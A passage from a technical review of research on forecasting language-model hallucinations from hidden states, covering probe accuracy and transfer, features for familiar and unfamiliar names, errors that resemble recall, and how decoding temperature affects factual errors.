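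KEEN was tested on six models from 2019 to 2023, using 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy. The number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a simple measure of fame, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32.

KEEN also gave one of the few forecasts for long answers. When Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B wrote whole biographies, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of true claims, so they accounted for 44% to 59% of the variation (the correlation squared). Predicting a share suits long text better than predicting a single right-or-wrong label. But the forecast covers the biography as a whole, so a reader can't use a low one to find which sentences to check.

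### From trivia to word problems

A probe that works only on the kind of question it was trained on has limited use, because users ask about many subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other subjects without retraining. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a text classifier that used the question's wording but not the model's hidden states. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

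| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

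On trivia, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. If new questions resemble the training questions, their wording can be enough to tell which ones are hard. The hidden states helped when the subject changed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, the probe scored 0.88 on cities and 0.77 on medals, compared with 0.67 and 0.57 for the text classifier.

All three methods failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't transfer to arithmetic reasoning, but it did transfer to sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty seems to be with problems that take several steps.

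A probe trained on math problems can do much better on math than one trained on trivia. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on math questions and averaged their results over GSM8K, the harder MATH dataset and a 2025 competition. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 for question length. So the hidden states contain information about success in mathematics that a probe trained on trivia misses.

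Even here, simple baselines sometimes outperformed the linear probe. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming tasks, word frequencies scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

Bhatnagar and colleagues report stronger results on factual questions, using a small transformer as the probe. On four question sets, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.75 to 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.71 to 0.82 for Llama 2 7B. It beat semantic entropy, which requires several finished answers, in 11 of 12 comparisons. Differences of a few hundredths in these results don't mean much, because some of the preprint's figures conflict. Its main results give 0.87 for Qwen on TriviaQA from the question alone, but a later test gives 0.82 when the probe also has the first 5% of the answer.

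### Questions about images

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to eight vision-language models, which take an image along with the text. It used 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks. A probe on the question's last token had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in seven of the models and 0.61 in the eighth, FastVLM-7B. A probe that used only the encoded image averaged 0.69 and reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so some of the risk is predictable before the model has combined the image with the question.

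These are among the highest scores for any forecast, but about two-thirds of the questions ask for a yes or a no. The answer to such a question is usually the first token, and the model computes that token's logits from the same hidden state that the probe uses at the final layer, so the forecast comes hardly earlier than the answer. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.86 for questions about attributes such as color, but only 0.69 for knowledge and identity, and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for time and video. The models hallucinated on 47% of the time and video questions, more than on any other kind.

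### Which layers carry the signal

Probes work poorly on the early layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the AUROC rose until about the middle of the model and then levelled off. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer for a forecast was somewhat later, typically layer 19 of 28, 25 of 36 and 53 of 64 in their three models. Bhatnagar and colleagues found the peak around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B but layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

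The best layer varies, even within one model. Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers of Llama 2 7B, while Bhatnagar and colleagues found a peak before the middle of the same model. Among the vision-language models, prediction worked best at the final layer of Gemma 3 12B and halfway through Molmo 7B. Researchers therefore have to choose the layer separately for each model and task, using questions they don't reuse for testing.

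Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialize in producing the next token and discard information about confidence that is no longer needed. That would explain a peak before the last layer, but their experiments don't test it. The early peak has a small practical benefit, because a probe at layer 25 of 36 can deliver its forecast when the model is about 70% of the way through processing the prompt.

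### What the finished answer adds

Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the same kind of attention probe with and without access to the finished answer. They trained all the probes on soft targets, the share of wrong answers among ten samples. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

| Model | SQuAD, before | SQuAD, after | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after |
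|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

In nearly every case, the forecasts were clearly better than question length and the model's stated confidence, which both scored between 0.48 and 0.61. One exception was Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the forecast scored 0.588 and question length scored 0.595.

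Soft targets raised the forecast's AUROC for every model on SQuAD and Natural Questions, by up to 0.05. On HotpotQA, they raised it by 0.08 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.05 for Llama 2 7B but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E2B, the scores with soft and right-or-wrong labels are identical to the last printed digit. Separately trained probes rarely agree that closely, so these ties may not be meaningful.

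Having the answer raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average on SQuAD, by less than 0.01 on Natural Questions and by about 0.07 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one article. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the larger increase to longer answers and more complex reasoning. All three datasets have short answers, so this comparison is better evidence about the number of reasoning steps than about answer length.

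The gap is likely to grow in both cases, because sampling limits how well even a perfect forecast can separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose half the prompts have a risk of 0.2, the other half have a risk of 0.8, and the forecast predicts each risk exactly. A wrong answer comes from a high-risk prompt 80% of the time, and a right answer comes from a low-risk prompt 80% of the time. The forecast therefore ranks a pair of one wrong and one right answer correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. In another 32% of pairs, both prompts have the same risk, and guessing gets half of these right, so the AUROC is 0.80. A detector that sees the answer could in principle reach 1, because it can tell apart two answers to the same prompt.

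Chance affects longer answers more because small risks of error add up, as in the earlier example of a biography with 20 claims. A good forecast can estimate the total risk, but only the written text shows whether a particular answer contains an error. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but errors can still be hard to predict from the hidden states of the prompt. In a solution with several steps, the model has to work out the first step before it can compute the second, and those hidden states may contain neither result.

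### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, so a prediction made "before the answer" could come before or after that reasoning. An earlier prediction can save thousands of tokens, while a later one saves few but can use hidden states that reflect the completed reasoning.

Lugoloobi and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort. Before the model began reasoning about a math problem, they predicted whether the most common of its five answers would be correct.

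| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems and its failures became harder to predict. This is probably because longer reasoning lets the model solve many of the problems that look hard at the outset, and the remaining failures depend on what happens during the reasoning. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the neural network's score of 0.76 as a sign that the information is still present in a less accessible form. But on a separate set of competition problems, the neural network's forecasts at high effort correlated at only 0.11 with the model's success rate, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

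Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, repeated the forecast at every tenth of the written solution. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, older models that reason step by step only when prompted to, and chose math problems so that half the solutions were correct. Before the first token, their probes were 60% to 76% accurate, depending on the model and dataset. BERT, a text classifier given only the words, was 54% to 69% accurate.

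Using the whole solution clearly improved accuracy only on multiple-choice algebra, where it rose from 60% before the first token to 69.4% for Llama, and from 64.7% to 80.2% for Mistral. On olympiad problems, accuracy for Llama was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% with the whole solution. With 1,000 test problems, chance alone typically moves these figures by about 1.4 points, so the olympiad difference could be due to chance.

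In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason at length, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Such a model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait", and tries again. They split the reasoning at these points and trained a probe to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-weight model on competition problems. This is closer to checking an answer than to forecasting one, but they also applied the probe earlier in each stretch of reasoning. For an 8-billion-weight model, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% once the intermediate answer was complete. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the stretch, 10% lower halfway and 5% lower at the 95% mark, so much of the improvement came just as the answer appeared.

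A forecast made late in the reasoning may therefore only check an answer the model has already written. Kirin ran into this problem with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. An earlier version of the experiment took hidden states from everything before the line "FINAL ANSWER", but an audit showed that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point.

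Kirin's later test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning from responses that had not yet stated an answer. On synthetic logic puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Much of the probe's performance could come from recognizing hard puzzles. On 1,164 further puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states.

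Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle. The probe gave the right one a better score in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detected something about the particular attempt. On a second set of puzzles, a fine-tuned language model reading the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of this information was also in the visible text. On school math problems, there were too few data to tell whether the effect exists.

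In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined which failures a probe misses at the end of the reasoning, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on hard math problems. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

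They then cut each failed solution at many points and had the model continue from each one, usually eight times. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start, and almost no continuation succeeded. In other cases the model could still reach a correct answer throughout, and another attempt might well have found it. In the rest, the model could recover until a particular step, such as a sign error, after which nearly every continuation failed.

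For the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined as at least 50% likely to be right, and about the same share of solutions to problems beyond the model's ability. It made this mistake on 47% of the solutions that were still recoverable, so it was least reliable on the problems where abstaining or switching to a stronger model would help most. A second probe, trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, tended to rate the ruined solutions lower than the recoverable ones. The hidden states therefore contain information that the first probe did not use, although the two probes also differed in other design choices.

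Finding the step that made a solution wrong was even harder. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the smaller model to find this step, but in ten runs it never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution.

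## Whether the signal tracks truth or familiarity

Probes that predict errors from the prompt have encouraged the claim that a language model "knows" when it is about to hallucinate. The claim rests on four premises:

1. The hidden state contains information about the coming error.
2. A simple probe can read that information.
3. The probe still works on new subjects.
4. The probe responds to whether the answer will be true, and not to something that usually goes with truth, such as a familiar subject.

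The results in the previous section support the first two, at least for short factual questions, but they don't show what the information is. A probe could score well because the hidden state shows that the question is hard, that the model has rarely seen the name in the question, or that the answer it is about to give is false. Only the last would fully justify the claim.

### What the question alone reveals

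*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measures how well the wording of a question predicts errors. Its classifier was trained on the output of sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights that can represent what a question is about but stores very few facts. On six datasets, the classifier predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83, without access to LLaMA's hidden states.

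Such a classifier can use several shortcuts. In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA got most questions right in some domains and most wrong in others, so the classifier can often predict whether an answer will be right by recognizing the domain. It can also use the question's format, since guessing gets half of all two-option questions right. And it can learn which kinds of question tend to have right answers marked wrong because the reference list omits them, such as "mathematics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field.

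Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts by testing on domains absent from the training questions. For Mintaka, they also removed the two-option questions. The table gives AUROCs for the sBERT classifier and for a small neural network that probes LLaMA's hidden states.

| Dataset | Question only, same domains | Probe, same domains | Question only, new domains | Probe, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
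| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The probe outperformed the sBERT classifier in every comparison, so LLaMA's hidden states contain information that the wording of the question does not. Seo and colleagues use the difference between the two AUROCs to measure the model's self-awareness, but it is not a clean measure. On ParaRel, the difference rises from 0.06 to 0.13 when the domains change, even though LLaMA is the same model in both tests.

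On new domains, a much simpler signal scored slightly higher than the probe on two of the three datasets. Seo and colleagues prompted LLaMA to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This scored 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka, but only 0.62 on Explain. The one-word instruction moves the answer to the first token, where its probability is available before the model generates any text.

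### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified one thing that hidden states contain beyond the topic of the question. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, $a_j$ is its strength in this hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes most of the $a_j$ to zero. The directions that remain, called features, often have a recognizable meaning.

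Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best ones, in the middle layers, distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature responds to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up movie *20 Angry Men*.

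To find out whether these features affect what the model does, Ferrando and colleagues changed them directly. They put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of the smaller model and added a multiple of the "unknown" direction to its hidden states:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The model then declined almost every question. Adding the "known" direction instead made it decline slightly less often, and when asked about Wilson Brown, it hallucinated an answer where the unmodified model had declined. Removing the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state, so that no layer could add to it, sharply reduced refusals. This suggests that the model normally relies on this direction when it declines. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

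The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the hidden states, and their effect was uneven. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it. With $\alpha$ at 200 to 400, it answered that it had no information about him, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Some attention components copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for names the model knew.

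There is good evidence that these features cause the model to decline or attempt an answer, but they describe the name, not the fact in question. In the prompts used to find them, the name comes before the kind of fact wanted, so the hidden state at the end of the name can't reflect which fact the prompt will ask for. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example where the name is familiar but the answer is wrong. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering with the features for known names still works on this wrong answer.

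A different feature comes closer to predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, leaving out refusals. They found a single feature at the end of the prompt that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on sentences about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

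### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, by mapping how strongly the features active on a prompt raise or lower one another. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it has no record of him. When given the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue without the chat format, it writes "Pickleball".

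The difference comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in every chat activate this group, so the model declines by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they found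 only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less than for Jordan, and weakening them enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the names.

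### Errors that resemble recall

Karpathy's case combines a familiar name with a fact the model doesn't have. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this kind of error occurs and whether detectors catch it. Its example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama's name and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model can produce "Chicago" by the same process that retrieves a true fact.

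The experiment itself covered four facts about people: father, mother, spouse and date of birth. Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", using greedy decoding. Cheang and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the person's name. They blocked attention to the tokens of the name, which prevents later tokens from using it, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the one with the name blocked, their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

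$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. In the Honolulu example at a temperature of 1, the divergence would be 0.16 if blocking Obama's name made all four cities equally likely.

Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For LLaMA, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

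They then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
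| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with best scores of 0.63 and 0.92. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed didn't solve the problem either, scoring 0.62 on LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 on the unassociated ones. The page views, which have nothing to do with the model, did nearly as well on unassociated errors as a probe on the model's hidden states.

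Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to decline prompts. This changes the weights, but it tests whether a model can learn to use a pattern in its hidden states. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA declined 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors. It also declined 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it treated these two groups almost alike. Training on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate on new prompts of that kind to only 33%. The training was a single pass over 2,000 examples, and more might work better.

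### How far the labels shape the result

Cheang and colleagues sort errors into the two groups by blocking attention to the name, so some of their findings follow from the definition. They acknowledge that associated errors must show strong attention to the name. As independent checks, they separately corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and found that both mattered for correct answers and associated errors. But the name can influence the next token only through attention. If blocking that attention changes little, corrupting the name must also change little, so the name check is less independent than it looks.

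Two other measurements, the length of the vectors for the names and the number of page views, don't depend on the attention step in this way. The vectors are about as long in associated errors as in correct answers, but about 5% shorter in unassociated errors in LLaMA's layers 10 to 15. Page views come from outside the model. The refusal experiment is also a separate test, because the labels determine which examples go into training but not what the model learns from them.

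The labels also make associated errors hard to detect, almost by design. If detectors mostly respond to how strongly an answer depends on the name, they lose their main cue when the errors are selected for having the strongest dependence. In the experiment, LLaMA's hidden states offered little to replace that cue. A probe trained specifically on associated errors reached only 0.69. That is better than chance, but some of it may come from correct answers with below-average dependence, which no associated error has by definition. For these models, the fourth premise therefore holds weakly at best.

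### Why errors about famous people are harder to catch

Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly page views. The table gives LLaMA's results for the least and most viewed groups.

| Outcome | Least viewed | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Suppose a forecast catches 90% of unassociated errors and half of associated ones. It would miss about 10 of every 95 errors about the least viewed people and about 10 of every 48 about the most viewed. Seven of those last 10 are associated errors. The forecast would miss twice as large a share of errors about famous people, whom users are more likely to ask about.

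Lowering the threshold catches more of these errors but also flags many correct answers. In one of Cheang and colleagues' tests, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged 7.5% of correct answers. At the same threshold, the detector for associated errors caught 60% of them and flagged 32% of correct answers.

A test set with many obscure names makes a forecast look better than it would be in use. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds of error separately. Grouping results by popularity is easier because it doesn't require access to the model's attention. Some methods have the confusion between truth and familiarity built in. HalluCana, for example, trains its classifier on labels based on word frequency.

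Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar weakness without using attention. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from four models with 7 to 8 billion weights and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognizing questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for recognizing those that produced the same wrong answer at least half the time. Semantic entropy also misses repeated errors, so combining a probe with sampling may not help much.

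### Transfer to other tasks and languages

The trivia probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also worked on cities and birth years but not on math word problems. Orgad and colleagues found similarly uneven results on a larger scale. They trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, math, common sense and movie reviews, and tested each probe on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but they are weaker evidence of a general signal than they seem, because a probe that ranked answers in exactly the wrong order counted as a success. The probes also scored little better than a simple method based on the logits of the answer's tokens.

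Probes transferred only between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several separate signals of truth, each tied to a skill. These probes had access to the finished answer. A forecast made before generation has less information, so it is unlikely to transfer better.

Transfer between languages looks much stronger at first. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered questions about a supplied passage, so an error here means the answer was unfaithful to that passage. Before the models answered, probes trained on English had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.92 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi had 0.94 to 0.95. Once the answer was finished,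 AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99.

These figures probably overstate the transfer. Singh created the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones with English, so the Hindi probes had already trained on a version of every test question. Oddly, the English probes apparently worked better in a language they had not trained on, since their forecasts scored only 0.76 to 0.77 on new English questions.

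The grading may explain this. An answer counted as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. By that standard, Mistral answered 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions faithfully. A correct reply in English would count as a hallucination if the reference answer was in Hindi. A probe could then score well by predicting which language the model will use, or by recognizing the few answers, such as numbers, that are written the same way in both languages.

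### The case for a general signal of truth

A general truth signal may exist even when a probe transfers poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue that hidden states contain both general and specialized directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of them. The probe may fail on other subjects because it relies mostly on the specialized directions.

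In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its original answer to match the view of a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the data did well on every type and on these cases too, so a single direction can separate true from false across all of them.

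Ying and colleagues could also predict when a probe would transfer. They compared the coefficients $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes with a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the test data vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data's hidden states. Weighting by $\Sigma$ reduces the influence of directions along which those states hardly differ. Most directions are like this, because the data effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. To compute it for a new subject, a developer would need a second probe trained on that subject, which would make the first largely unnecessary.

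This is the best counterargument to the view that each skill has its own signal, but it doesn't establish that a probe can forecast hallucinations. The probe that worked on every type of data in the test had been trained on all of them, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new type. The test also used statements that were already written, and a model that can recognize a false statement may still produce a false answer from a strong association.

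Orgad and colleagues provide further evidence that finished answers carry a signal of truth. They used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to the same question. This raised accuracy substantially, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no single answer consistently. Since all 30 answers respond to the same question about the same subject, neither the question's difficulty nor the model's familiarity with the subject can explain the probe's choice.

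A forecast can't be used for this comparison because all 30 answers start from the same prompt. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is strong right after the prompt, fades as the model writes, and peaks at the tokens that contain the actual answer. They suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. The early signal is still useful for deciding when to search or abstain, but it can be high for a famous person even when the model is about to give a wrong answer.

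## When the choice of a token causes an error and when it does not

Changing the sampling method can reduce hallucination only if the choice of tokens contributes to the error. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues call decoding a major source of hallucination. They reason that a model's internal state often indicates that its answer is wrong, so a better way of choosing tokens might have avoided the error. But some false answers occur under every decoding method, because the right token has too low a score or because the model never learned the fact.

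### Four kinds of next-token distribution

The examples below use invented probabilities and treat each answer as a single token. In an unlucky draw, the right token is the most probable one, but the software happens to sample another. This can happen in the Honolulu example at a temperature of 1:

| Next token | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 64.4% | Yes |
| Chicago | 23.7% | No |
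| Jakarta | 8.7% | No |
| Boston | 3.2% | No |

As shown earlier, greedy decoding, a lower temperature and a stricter top-p threshold all help here.

Small risks of error add up over a long answer, as in the example of the 20-claim biography, but decoding can reduce them. Suppose an answer contains ten factual tokens, such as names and dates, and the model assigns 95% probability to the right token and 5% to a wrong one each time. The chance of sampling all ten correctly is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

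| Decoding | Risk at each factual token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.3 | 9.4% | 37% |
| Temperature 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.5% | 86% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.3% | 97% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

A wrong favorite is harder to fix. The right token is among the candidates, but another one outranks it:

| Next token | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 64.4% | No |
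| Honolulu | 23.7% | Yes |
| Jakarta | 8.7% | No |
| Boston | 3.2% | No |

In this case, greedy decoding and low temperatures make the error more likely, and raising the temperature to 2 increases the probability of "Honolulu" to only 27.6%. A remedy has to change the ranking of the tokens, which requires extra information, such as a retrieved document or a second prediction to compare with the first.

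Another option is to sample several answers and have a checker choose one. Ten samples at a temperature of 1 include Honolulu at least once 93% of the time. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies this setting with a score that counts a question as solved if any of $K$ samples is right. Harder questions are less likely to share a good temperature, but a single temperature tuned to $K$ usually does almost as well as the best mixture of temperatures. A high score is useful only if someone can recognize the right answer among the samples.

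With a missing fact, such as Kalai's birthday in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, the model has nothing to rank. The distribution might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.0% | No |
| 15 June | 0.5% | No |
| 3 July | 0.5% | No |
| "I don't know" | 0.4% | Yes |
| The right date | 0.3% | Yes, but only by luck |
| The 361 other dates together | 97.3% | No |

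Greedy decoding gives 1 January every time, and sampling finds the right date about once in 300 tries. Reordering the dates can't help, because the model has no information about which one is right. The system has to search for the date or abstain. A decoding method could raise the score of "I don't know", but it would need a signal for when to do so, such as a forecast from the prompt.

The last situation is a free choice, where several continuations are fine. Asked in which city Obama was born, a model could start its reply in any of these ways:

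| Next token | Probability | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | 64.4% | Yes |
| He | 23.7% | Yes |
| Obama | 8.7% | Yes |
| Honolulu | 3.2% | Yes |

No remedy is necessary, and a stricter sampling rule would only make the replies less varied.

These four probabilities are the same as in the unlucky draw, so both distributions have an entropy of 1.37 bits. But sampling had a 35.6% risk of giving a false answer there and has no such risk here. A rule that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish the two cases. Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two examples, a question about a movie's screenwriter and the start of a new sentence. They train a small extra model to tell such cases apart.

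The four probabilities are the same in the case where the top token is wrong, so the distribution doesn't show whether the top token is right. Greedy decoding can still be the most accurate choice on average. Suppose a model gives these probabilities on many questions, and each candidate is right as often as its probability suggests. Greedy decoding is then right 64.4% of the time. Sampling is right only when the drawn token is the correct one, which happens with probability $0.644^2 + 0.237^2 + 0.087^2 + 0.032^2$, or 48%.

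*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that greedy decoding is optimal under certain conditions. In one of its tests, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, was 73.2% accurate with greedy decoding and 68.8% to 71.8% accurate with two sampling methods. However, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur warn in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) that greedy and low-temperature decoding can lock in a wrong top token.

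### How much temperature changes accuracy

If most false answers came from unlucky token draws, lowering the temperature would remove most of them. The results in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) seem to support this. The researchers sampled ten short answers per question at each temperature step from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell for all five models as the temperature rose, and in some cases the smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

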